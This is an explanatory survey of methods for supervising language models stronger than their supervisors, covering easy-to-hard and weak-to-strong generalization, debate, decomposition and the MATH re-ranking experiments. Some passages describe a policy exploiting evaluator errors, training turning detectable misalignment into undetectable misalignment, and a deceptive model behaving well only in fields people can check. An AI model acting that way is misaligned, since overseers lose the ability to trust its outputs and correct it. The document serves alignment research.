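# Combining easy-to-hard supervision with weak-to-strong training and other oversight methods

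## Two gaps in supervision and the methods that address them

Developers of large language models first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then adjust it with a far smaller amount of human supervision (fine-tuning). The supervision may consist of correct answers or of judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make a model follow instructions, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The quality of the people's judgement limits how well this procedure works.

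Human judgement becomes unreliable when tasks are hard enough. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. People also make mistakes on much smaller tasks. PhD holders and students can be wrong as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics questions with objective answers, according to earlier work cited in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024).

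Supervision can fall short in two ways. Suppose a group of teachers labels solutions as correct or incorrect for problems from MATH, a benchmark that sorts competition questions into five levels of difficulty. The teachers might label solutions at levels 1 to 3 almost without error but be unable to label those at levels 4 and 5. This is the difficulty gap, and a model trained on these labels has to generalize to the harder problems, which are the ones that matter. Alternatively, the teachers might label solutions at every level but be worse at the task than the model that learns from them. This is the supervisor gap, and the model has to learn from labels that are sometimes wrong without picking up its teachers' mistakes.

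### Four families of method

Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when a model trained only on reliable labels for easy problems performs well on hard ones. In the marking example, the developer fine-tunes a model on the teachers' verdicts for levels 1 to 3 and then tests its verdicts on level 5 solutions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) creates this gap on the same benchmark by providing questions, worked solutions and answers at levels 1 to 3 but only questions at levels 4 and 5. Its main finding is that evaluators, which are models that score answers, can learn from the easy levels and still score harder solutions usefully. Methods of this kind assume that a pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge and that easy examples are enough to bring it out.

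Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model (the student) trains on a weaker supervisor's labels and outperforms that supervisor. Here, a small model marks solutions at all five levels, getting a fair share wrong, and a large model trained on those marks then marks more accurately than the small one. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since the training objective rewards the student for copying the supervisor, errors included. Burns and colleagues are hopeful because the supervisor only has to indicate which of the student's existing abilities is wanted, not teach it mathematics.

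Scalable oversight improves the supervisor rather than the student, usually with AI help. For example, a teacher who cannot follow a level 5 proof might get a critic model that points to the line where the proof divides by something that could be zero. The teacher can then check that one line. In debate, another such method, two models argue for and against the solution and the teacher decides who won. In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh describes the aim as making the overseer stronger than the system it oversees, and treats this as orthogonal to improving what a student learns from a weak overseer. On that view, researchers should combine the two freely and compare methods of each kind against baselines of the other.

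Unsupervised elicitation uses no external labels. The developer looks for a set of verdicts that fit together, assuming that the true verdicts are the ones the model finds most coherent, though a coherent set can still be wrong. For instance, two solutions to the same problem with different final answers cannot both be right, and a model's verdict on one solution should be predictable from its verdicts on the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces an algorithm for this, Internal Coherence Maximization. In its large-scale version, the pretrained model first guesses a verdict for every item. The algorithm repairs verdicts that contradict each other and splits the items into several parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on all the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the items it did not see. It then repairs contradictions again, merges the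 new verdicts and repeats. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones have matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

Researchers draw these boundaries differently. Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, place easy-to-hard generalization under weak-to-strong generalization, while the 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues introduces it as an answer to the "scalable oversight problem". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* groups debate with the coherence methods. The useful questions about any method are which labels it uses and whether it tries to improve the labels or what the model learns from them.

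### The three-step experiment

No broadly superhuman model existed in 2023, so nobody could directly test people supervising one. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisors. Their experiment has three steps, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes as the pipeline that later work adopted.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. On the language tasks it trains on half of the data and then labels the other half, which it has not seen.
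2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune the large model on correct labels instead. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do if supervision were not the problem.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) puts the three scores together:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

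A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Suppose the weak supervisor marks 90.0% of solutions correctly, the student 91.5% and the ceiling model 93.4%. The student gained 1.5 of a possible 3.4 points, so its PGR is about 0.44.

A PGR of 44% here means the student's error rate fell only from 10.0% to 8.5%. With a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling at 90%, the same PGR would mean a gain of 13 points. A small gap between supervisor and ceiling also makes PGR noisy. On a test of 1,000 solutions, the standard error of the student's accuracy alone is about 0.9 points, or about 26 points of PGR in the first example.

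PGR has another defect when methods are combined, because improving the weak supervisor changes the baseline. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization complementary and use the first to improve the weak supervisor before the second begins. Suppose this raises the supervisor in the example from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the student that learns from it reaches 92.2%. The student is better than before, yet PGR against the new supervisor drops to 0.7/1.9, or 37%. Against the original, unaided supervisor it is 2.2/3.4, or 65%. A PGR for a combined method means little without knowing which supervisor was used to calculate it, and the raw accuracies are safer to compare.

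### What the founding experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute, on 22 language-classification data sets, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. With plain fine-tuning, students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the share of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) varied widely. On the language tasks, PGR stayed above 20% even across very wide gaps in compute, and the largest students often passed 50%. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, it was usually around 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. This is discouraging because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants.

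A small change to the training objective did much better on language tasks. In ordinary fine-tuning the student pays a penalty for departing from the weak label. The paper's auxiliary confidence loss moves part of that penalty, with weight α, onto departures from the student's own firm opinion:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}(x))$$

Here f(x) is the student's predicted probability on item x, f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's, f̂(x) is the student's own prediction converted to 0 or 1, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of mismatch between a prediction and its target. Over the first fifth of training, α rises from zero to at most 0.75, so the student relies more on its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The gain disappeared or became a small loss when supervisor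 and student were close in size. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's own summary, reports that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size helped mainly on chess.

Hase and colleagues took up the other gap. They fitted open models, chiefly Meta's Llama-2-70b, to easy questions only, sometimes no more than ten of them in a prompt, and tested on hard ones. Hardness had seven definitions, among them school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. Their metric, the supervision gap recovered, resembles PGR but has different endpoints:

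$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, after training on easy data, hard data, or no data. SGR was mostly between 70% and 100%, so training on easy labels improved accuracy nearly as much as training on hard ones. SGR declined as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, it was 74% after training on 8th-grade questions and 57% after training on 3rd-grade questions. When the labels had simulated error rates of 10% for easy data and 20% for hard data, models trained on the easy data did better than those trained on the hard data on hard questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark.

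Hase and colleagues use the strong model before any training as their baseline, because that model may already be far ahead of a trained weak one. In the chess results of Burns and colleagues, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model did with no fine-tuning. PGR can hide this loss, because a student made worse by training can still beat its supervisor and earn a positive PGR.

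Later evidence on easy data is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of existing models had answered them, divided each benchmark into ten bins of increasing difficulty, and trained models on one bin at a time. The models generalized best to neighbouring bins and progressively worse to distant ones, in some cases scoring lower than before training. Burns and colleagues had already found something similar in chess, where training on easy puzzles did not improve performance on the hardest ones.

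The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues define difficulty by what models get wrong, while Hase and colleagues mostly define it by what people find hard, and the two measures barely correlate on most benchmarks. In three benchmarks that Kordi and colleagues plotted, each level of human difficulty included questions from the whole range of model difficulty. A set of questions that people find easy may therefore include many correctly labeled questions that a model finds hard, which could partly explain why easy data worked so well. Human difficulty is the relevant measure for supervision because it determines which labels people can trust.

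### Why the two gaps occur together

Experiments separate the two gaps by design. Hase and colleagues mostly give the model clean labels on easy items, while Burns and colleagues give it weak labels on all items. Real supervisors produce both conditions at once because their accuracy depends on the problem. Burns and colleagues describe a supervisor who does well on easy examples and poorly on hard ones as a natural kind of systematic error.

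Suppose teachers mark 98% of solutions correctly at levels 1 to 3 and 70% at levels 4 and 5. These figures are invented but plausible. Given the mix of levels in MATH, the teachers are right about 83% of the time, and roughly 95% of their mistakes are on the hard levels. The developer can keep the labels for the hard levels and face a supervisor gap, or discard them and face a difficulty gap.

Mistakes of this sort also do more harm than the same number of random ones. A student with enough data can average out random errors, but it can learn errors that follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case by writing the weak supervisor's verdict into each prompt, which made it trivial to copy, and average PGR under plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. A supervisor that approved any long and confident proof at level 5 would cause a milder form of this problem.

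Helping the supervisor also has a limit. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) considers tasks that are too hard for the supervisor to solve or judge, where the signal may be systematically wrong, and notes that this limits both scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two approaches to such tasks: training on an easier proxy and trusting the transfer, or breaking the task into pieces that people can supervise. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post from the OpenAI team behind the 2023 experiments, calls the first approach a "leap of faith on generalization". The three-step experiment doesn't require this leap because the experimenters have the correct labels for every hard item.

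Ansh suggests a way to reduce the gap in difficulty between the tasks a model trains on and the tasks people cannot check. Tasks that people can check are not always easier than tasks they cannot. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as alignment research, and people may have put more work into learning how to evaluate it. A developer could train a model on hard but checkable fields and hope it generalizes to a different field of similar difficulty. The model would then need to generalize across subjects rather than levels of difficulty, which Ansh expects to be easier, based on intuition rather than experiment.

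## Choosing where each method enters the pipeline

A developer who trains a model on human supervision makes five choices, and each one can improve or degrade the supervision. For a model that has to solve competition mathematics, the choices are:

1. Which problems to label: levels 1 to 3 only, all five levels, or the ones the teachers feel sure about.
2. Who labels them: teachers working alone, teachers with a critic or a debate to help them, or a small model in their place.
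3. How the evaluator learns from the labels, for example with or without a confidence loss.
4. How the policy learns to write solutions that the evaluator scores highly.
5. How to check the finished policy.

Easy-to-hard methods act on the first choice, scalable oversight on the second and weak-to-strong methods mostly on the third. Policy training is harder on the evaluator than an accuracy test, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, including answers the evaluator overrates. For example, if the evaluator wrongly approves a kind of bad proof that appears in 1 of every 200 ordinary solutions, the policy may learn to write that kind of proof most of the time.

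In December 2023 Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI experiments, listed eight ways to join weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He described each in a few sentences, without experiments. Many need a strong reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods, and he noted that his team had not yet studied how well such a model withstands optimization. Ansh, writing around the same time, gave a practical reason why nobody had joined the two approaches. Scalable oversight needs a weak supervisor that can at least follow instructions, while weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the supervisor is far behind the student. No pair of models available in 2023 met both conditions.

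### Better labels for a stronger evaluator

The first combination on Leike's list changes choices 2 and 3. People compare pairs of answers with AI assistance from recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned from human preferences help people evaluate the next ones. The developer then uses the best available weak-to-strong method to turn the most capable model into a reward model, and trains agents against it.

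This assumes that assistance makes people more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites one experiment in which people working with a model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone, and other work in which the benefit depended heavily on the task. A developer would have to measure the benefit on the task at hand, using some problems with known answers.

It also assumes that a strong reward model learns what the labellers meant, but Burns and colleagues got their weakest results in reward modelling. Their best remedy was an extra round of fine-tuning on the comparison data without labels. When they also stopped training at the point of highest test accuracy, the recovered share of the gap became competitive with that in chess and the language tasks. However, choosing that stopping point requires correct labels, which a developer facing unlabelled hard tasks doesn't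 have.

A reward model can also learn patterns specific to one data set. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on preference labels from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, then tested them on other data sets about the same quality, such as harmlessness. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the data set its training labels came from, but by only 0.52 on another. A student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537% on the same data set it was trained for, mostly because the supervisor and the ceiling were almost level, and a slightly negative transfer score on different data. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained model's internal representations gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on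 a new data set. A developer who collects AI-assisted comparisons on one kind of request should therefore expect to lose some of the gain on another.

The main drawback is the human time it takes, since a person has to read the answers and the assistance for every comparison. The combination suits tasks where people miss flaws but recognise them once somebody points them out.

Leike's debate version works the same way. People judge a set of debates, and the developer trains a strong model on the verdicts to judge new debates, rather than training the debaters on the verdicts directly. A few thousand human verdicts could then supervise many more debates. This works only if the side with the better case wins often enough for the verdicts to be informative, and if that pattern holds on topics that no person judged. Debate is the natural choice when an answer is too long to check but a dispute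 about it narrows to a point that a person can settle.

Ansh proposes a protocol that also selects which labels to train on. A rater compares two answers after reading the model's own critiques of both, then records a preference and how confident they are in it. The developer trains the reward model only on the confident comparisons, or on all of them with a loss that rewards confident predictions. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this filter without people or critiques, keeping the 5% to 20% of labels on which the weak supervisor was most confident. It helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Confident labels tend to be on easy items, so the filter removes errors but also makes the training set easier than the full set. The filter also works only if more confident labels are more accurate, which was true for the small models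 in that test but might not be for a rater who has just read a persuasive critique.

A reader replying to Ansh suggested that when the student cannot tell which of two things the supervisor wants, it could construct new examples that distinguish them and are simple enough for the supervisor to label well. This would need a reliable measure of the student's uncertainty. The reader suggested using several models to get one, which multiplies the compute needed.

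*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) was an early attempt at this kind of combination. Strong models helped weak teachers with their evaluations, and the researchers combined several teachers, in sequence or in parallel. They worked on the teachers because strengthening the student alone widens the gap it has to generalize across.

### Splitting the task

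Another of Leike's combinations changes the tasks people label rather than the labels themselves. The developer repeatedly splits a task into subtasks until they cannot be split further. A reward model trained on human preferences with weak-to-strong methods then supervises the smallest subtasks. This is the natural choice for work whose structure people understand, such as a long program made of functions with clear specifications.

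The combination assumes that correct pieces add up to a correct whole. If a task has 20 pieces and each is independently right 98% of the time, all of them are right only 67% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies correlated errors as the weak point of decomposition for research tasks. A safety assessment might rest on 20 experiments that share one questionable assumption, and its conclusion would be overconfident even if each experiment were sound up to its stated uncertainty. According to the paper, existing protocols have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

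Ansh's second protocol uses decomposition to build the supervisor. A person splits a task and hands the subtasks to copies of a model W, and a stronger model S learns to imitate the whole team, written Amp(H, W). This imitation step comes from iterated amplification, an older proposal that alternates between the teamwork and the imitation. As in weak-to-strong training, the hope is that S will do better than the team it copies. Ansh suggests adding random noise to the labels so that S cannot simply learn to simulate the team.

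When Burns and colleagues added noise, students became worse at simulating the supervisor, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. In a separate synthetic test, they added varying amounts of noise to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce exactly. The student averaged out the noise and finished close to the supervisor's accuracy, but did not exceed it as intended. Without a better way to discourage copying, the main benefit of this protocol is speed, because S gives in one pass an answer that took a person and many model calls. That speed is useful when the team is clearly more accurate than S alone but too slow to use on every task.

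### Training the policy directly, or dividing up the tasks

Two more of Leike's combinations skip the evaluator. One trains a strong model on human demonstrations with a weak-to-strong method, then uses the resulting policy to help people oversee other models. Faults in the policy can pass into the help it gives and from there into new labels. The other applies scalable oversight first and weak-to-strong training second, so the last step relies on generalization, with no further supervision to correct it.

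Training the policy on demonstrations, without an evaluator, removes the risk that it learns to exploit one. But people then have to write good answers instead of recognising them, which is usually harder; Leike reports that OpenAI's labellers could judge work well above the level they could produce. Demonstrations make sense when experts can do the task but have time for only a few examples. If an evaluator cannot safely serve as a training target, Burns and colleagues suggest that people could instead question it by hand, as an oracle, and use its answers to help develop something more robust.

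Leike would also divide the work by task, using scalable oversight where people can supervise, perhaps with recursive help, and generalization elsewhere. He lists three kinds of tasks for generalization: those where judging an answer is no easier than producing one, those that change between training and deployment, and those with very little supervision data. People can easily put a task in the wrong group, because they don't always notice when they can no longer judge the answers.

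### Training with one method and checking with another

The last two of Leike's combinations use the second method only at choice 5. A developer could train a policy with scalable oversight and then score it with a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods on unassisted human labels. Or the developer could train against the weak-to-strong reward model and then test whether people can find problems in the finished model's behaviour with that model's help. This second check is weaker than it looks, because the assistant has the same weights as the policy and may overlook the same faults.

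Keeping a method out of training gives up training signal, but *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example of why that can be worthwhile. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If the developer trains against the test, probably only about 10% of the models that pass will be aligned, because training turns detectable faults into undetectable ones. If the developer instead keeps the test out of training, discards every model that fails and tries another idea, 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, of the models that pass will be aligned.

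On those numbers only 18% of models pass, so the developer trains between five and six models for each one that does. The benefit also shrinks quickly under worse assumptions. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Developers also use earlier validation scores to choose what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random, which brings back some of the pressure the procedure was meant to avoid. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to the strict division because ordinary training objectives already contain many signals correlated with alignment, and some do more good in training than held back for validation. If one of two oversight methods is harder to fool, it is probably sensible to train on that one and keep the other for the final check.

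### Moving between fields instead of levels

Ansh's proposal to train on hard fields where people can check the answers changes choice 1 by offering an alternative to labelling easy problems. Hase and colleagues found that labelling easy problems can be the better choice when hard labels cost more to collect. Ansh picked cryptography because a safety argument for very capable AI will need a similar robustness to adversaries. Checkable fields also let developers run sandwiching experiments on the same models they plan to deploy. In these experiments, non-experts supervise a model, and developers use experts' answers to measure how well the non-experts did. Ansh expects transfer across difficulty to become necessary eventually, but only after AI systems have contributed a lot of safety research.

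The case against relying on difficulty levels has grown since he wrote. Kordi and colleagues found the limits they measured at every model size and in every model family they tested. That doesn't make transfer between fields any better. *Generalization Analogies* (2023), a collection of tests for extending oversight to hard-to-measure tasks, separates changes of skill from changes of difficulty, which it defines by how many English speakers could evaluate the task. The two kinds of change could therefore be compared directly. The results of Le and colleagues are a reason for caution, because their reward models did worse when moved between data sets concerning the same quality, a much smaller jump than the one from cryptography to alignment research. However, their students learned from weak labels, while Ansh's would learn from strong ones.

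Ansh raises the main objection. A model can probably distinguish a checkable field from the field that matters, so a deceptive model could behave well in the first and badly in the second. Even without deception, a model might learn to be careful about security proofs, where training penalized every mistake, but learn nothing about judging ambiguous experiments.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect that. It separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Cryptography has many crisp tasks, while much of alignment research is fuzzy. Ansh makes a similar concession in a footnote, where he says he has in mind a move from cryptography to another part of computer science and would expect a move to population ethics to be harder than a move up in difficulty. *Can we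 safely automate alignment research* suggests making the move smaller by starting with the alignment research that people can evaluate, through experiments or formal methods, and using it to help automate the rest.

### Is weak-to-strong generalization a method?

Leike and Ansh treat weak-to-strong generalization as something a developer can apply, while others describe it as a model of the problem. Burns and colleagues present their experiment as an analogy for people supervising superhuman models and say researchers can use it to compare scalable oversight methods with generalization methods. They also call weak-to-strong techniques a possible ingredient of an alignment plan. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) calls weak-to-strong generalization a phenomenon and an analogy, then describes the framework as merging with scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026)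 uses "weak-to-strong supervision" as a stand-in problem for scalable oversight, by which it means the whole field of aligning models smarter than people.

The disagreement affects what a combination contains. If weak-to-strong generalization is only the finding that students often beat their supervisors, then "debate plus weak-to-strong generalization" means debate followed by ordinary fine-tuning, in the hope that the student will beat its supervisor. It becomes a method when the developer names a change to training, such as the confidence loss. Weak labels can be useful even if the strong model is honest and could label the data itself, because in the intended use people do the labelling, and their labels carry information about what they want.

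If the experiment is a model of the problem, its findings have to carry over to other settings, and in the Anthropic study they did so only partly. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better weak-to-strong methods on a chat data set and raised PGR from 0.23, the best two human researchers had managed, to 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

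### Matching the combination to the task

| Situation | Combination | Choices it changes | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People miss flaws but recognise them when shown | Strong reward model trained on AI-assisted comparisons | 2, 3 | Assistance improves accuracy on this task; the reward model holds up on new data and under optimization | Human time on every comparison |
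| Answers are too long to check, but disputes narrow to a checkable point | Strong model trained on human verdicts in debates | 2, 3 | The better case usually wins; verdicts carry over to new topics | Running and judging the debates |
| Labels are very inaccurate, around 60% | Reward model trained on confident comparisons only | 1, 3 | Confidence tracks accuracy | Most of the labels, and the hard items first |
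| The task has parts that people can check | Decomposition, with a reward model supervising the smallest parts | 1, 2, 3 | Correct parts make a correct whole | Designing the split; errors that add up |
| A person with several model copies beats the strong model but is slow | Strong model imitates the team | 2, 4 | The student at least matches the team | Many model calls and human hours per example |
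| Experts can do the task but have little time | Weak-to-strong training on demonstrations | 2, 4 | The student learns the goal and not the experts' limits | Expert time |
| People can supervise some tasks and not others | Scalable oversight where it works, generalization elsewhere | 1, 2, 3 | Somebody can tell the two kinds of task apart | Running two systems |
| Two methods work, and retraining is affordable | Train with one, check with the other | 5 | The check stays out of training; some training ideas succeed | Several training runs for each success |
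| Nobody can check the target field, but a hard neighbouring field has known answers | Strong supervision in the neighbouring field | 1 | Behaviour transfers, and the model doesn't treat the fields differently | Expert labels; no direct test in the target field |

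## Training an evaluator on easy problems to supervise a stronger model

An evaluator trained only on easy problems can also supervise a policy on hard ones. If the policy is the larger model, the setup has both the difficulty gap and the supervisor gap. The main test of this idea is *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by Zhiqing Sun, Longhui Yu and colleagues, which uses competition problems from MATH.

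This approach depends on solutions being easier to judge than to write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives some theoretical support in the case of evaluators that score an answer using the probability a language model assigns to it. To separate right answers from wrong ones, such an evaluator needs to raise the probability of the right answers by at most a constant factor. A model could therefore judge solutions that it would almost never write itself. The theorem describes what an evaluator needs to judge well, but doesn't imply that a model will learn this from easy examples.

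### The procedure

Sun and colleagues kept 500 MATH problems for testing and 500 for validation, and trained on the other 11,500 or so problems in their pool. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. Their models came from Llemma, a family of open mathematics models, in sizes of 7 and 34 billion parameters (7B and 34B).

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on worked solutions to easy problems. This is the policy.
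2. Train an evaluator on labelled solutions to easy problems.
3. Have the policy write many solutions to problems at every level.
4. Have the evaluator score each solution without access to the correct answer.
5. Use the scores to select an answer, or to train the policy further.

The worked solutions came from GPT-4 or ChatGPT and stood in for human demonstrations. One set of experiments used PRM800K, a data set in which people marked individual solution steps as right or wrong. The other used MetaMath, whose solutions came from ChatGPT, and a program estimated the step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes estimating a step's label by having a model write several continuations from that step and taking the fraction that reach the known answer. People don't have to mark steps, but this method still requires correct final answers, which the developer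 has only for easy problems.

An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution is correct, while a process reward model scores each step. Sun and colleagues also trained a combined model on both solution and step labels. They tested 7B versions on balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%. The combined model judged 74.4% of complete solutions correctly, compared with 71.7% for the outcome model and 63.5% for the process model. On single steps it scored 79.8%, close to the process model's 80.4%. Combining the labels helped on PRM800K but made little difference on MetaMath, probably because MetaMath's step labels were estimated from final answers.

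Two methods use the evaluator's scores without further training the policy. Best-of-n samples n solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In one level 5 problem, a robot covers a kilometre in 2.5 hours and crosses a hallway in 90 seconds, and the task is to find the hallway's length. The policy mixed up hours and seconds and gave the wrong answer, 36 metres, 139 times. It gave the right answer, 10 metres, 99 times. The evaluator's scores added up to 11.3 for 36 metres and 23.7 for 10 metres, so weighted voting returned the right answer.

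### A 7B evaluator with a 34B policy

Both gaps are present when the 7B evaluator scores the 34B policy's solutions. After fine-tuning on easy PRM800K data, the 34B policy solved 46.0% of the test problems by majority vote over 256 samples, and the 7B policy solved 36.0%. Sun and colleagues still improved the 34B policy's results by re-ranking its solutions with the 7B evaluator. The reverse pairing, a 34B evaluator with a 7B policy, produced what they call a significant improvement. They chart both results but don't state the size of either gain in the text, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not how much accuracy is lost by using the smaller evaluator.

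Here, the evaluator only chooses among solutions the policy has already written, so it cannot help if none of them is correct. For many level 5 problems, the models produced no correct solution even with a large number of samples. Re-ranking still worked well, and the 34B policy reached 52.5% with 1,024 samples per problem. Re-ranking's advantage over majority voting was also larger on hard problems than on easy ones, which is the paper's main evidence that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than policies do.

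The 34B model has about five times as many parameters as the 7B model, so their training compute differs by less than one order of magnitude if both were trained on similar amounts of text. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike guessed that evaluation being easier than generation would cover a gap of one to two orders of magnitude. The 7B and 34B pairing is consistent with his guess, but the gap is too small to test it.

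The result also carried over to programming problems from APPS, a benchmark with introductory, interview and competition levels. The evaluator was the same size as the policy and trained only on introductory problems. With 34B models, a single attempt was fully correct on 6.0% of interview problems, while the evaluator's choice from 16 programs was fully correct on 10.7%. On competition problems, the share rose from 1.0% to 3.0%, or from one problem to three. The policy had written at least one correct program for 18.3% of the interview problems and 8.0% of the competition problems, so the evaluator often failed to choose a correct program when there was one. In mathematics, evaluators generalized best on algebra and precalculus and worst on counting and probability, so a developer would need to check each kind of problem separately.

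### What reinforcement learning added

Re-ranking has to sample many solutions for every new problem and leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning uses the evaluator's scores to change the policy. Sun and colleagues compared three algorithms. ReST fine-tunes the policy on sampled solutions that reach the right answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse solutions, in several rounds. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples solutions throughout training and adjusts the policy after each batch. On easy problems, the reward could take into account whether the final answer was correct. In runs that used only easy supervision, the reward on hard problems came from the evaluator alone.

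All of these runs used a 7B evaluator and a 7B policy, so the paper includes no run where a weaker evaluator trains a stronger policy. Its evidence for combining the two gaps comes from re-ranking.

The table gives the MetaMath results, with one attempt per test problem. The counts in the last column assume a test set of 238 easy and 262 hard problems, which fits the percentages.

| Training after fine-tuning on easy data | Problems used | Correct answers used | Evaluator used | Easy | Hard | All | Hard problems solved |
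|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% | 39 |
| ReST | Easy | Easy | No | 50.4% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 38 |
| PPO | Easy | Easy | No | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% | 40 |
| DPO | Easy | Easy | Yes | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 42 |
| PPO | All | Easy | Yes | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 42 |
| DPO | All | Easy | Yes | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% | 28 |
| PPO | All | All | No | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% | 35 |
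| DPO | All | All | Yes | 47.9% | 12.2% | 29.2% | 32 |

The main result is a rise in the overall score from 28.8% to 34.0%, or 26 more problems solved, of which 23 are easy and 3 are hard. A 15% score on the 262 hard problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or roughly six problems, so a gain of three is well within the noise. The 28.8% baseline is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports 30.0% for a 7B model fine-tuned on the same easy data, with the same 14.9% on hard problems. Using that baseline would reduce the overall gain from 5.2 points to 4.0.

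Little of the improvement can be credited to the evaluator. PPO on easy problems with correct answers and no evaluator already reached 32.2%. The run that added both the evaluator and the hard problems solved nine more problems, two of them hard, but their separate contributions are unknown. DPO with the evaluator matched that run's score without using hard problems. On PRM800K, the overall gain was larger, from 19.8% to 29.4%, and the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39, but PPO with easy answers alone already solved 37.

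When DPO also trained on hard problems, with the evaluator as their only judge, the policy solved 28 hard problems, 11 fewer than before reinforcement learning. PPO used the same kind of evaluator on the same problems without a drop, so the evaluator misjudging hard solutions may not explain the DPO result. The DPO run is also difficult to interpret because its training pairs required a score difference greater than 1. The evaluator contributed up to 1 and a correct final answer another 1, so the difference on a hard problem without a known answer could never exceed 1. Under that rule, hard problems would have supplied no pairs.

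Sun and colleagues emphasise that their best policy, with supervision on easy problems only, beat models trained on all levels. The best earlier result with reinforcement learning was 33.0%, five problems fewer than theirs, and fine-tuning on all levels gave 31.4%. These are weak baselines for hard problems, since the model fine-tuned on all levels solved only 13.7% of them, less than the model fine-tuned on easy ones. Adding correct answers for hard problems didn't help in reinforcement learning either. On PRM800K, PPO trained only on hard problems, with their correct answers, scored 9.2% on the hard test problems, below the 12.2% it started from. A likely reason is that a 7B policy rarely solves a hard problem, so it seldom earns a reward, and it earns some of those rewards for solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. A stronger policy might make better use of hard labels,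 which could change the comparison with easy-only supervision.

Another, more basic problem is the choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training. In every reinforcement learning run, Sun and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The validation problems covered all five levels, and by the proportions in MATH about 270 of the 500 were hard. Correct answers to hard problems therefore helped decide when training stopped, although they were never used as a reward. A developer with no reliable labels above level 3 would have to choose the stopping point using easy problems, and the score on hard problems might already be falling by then.

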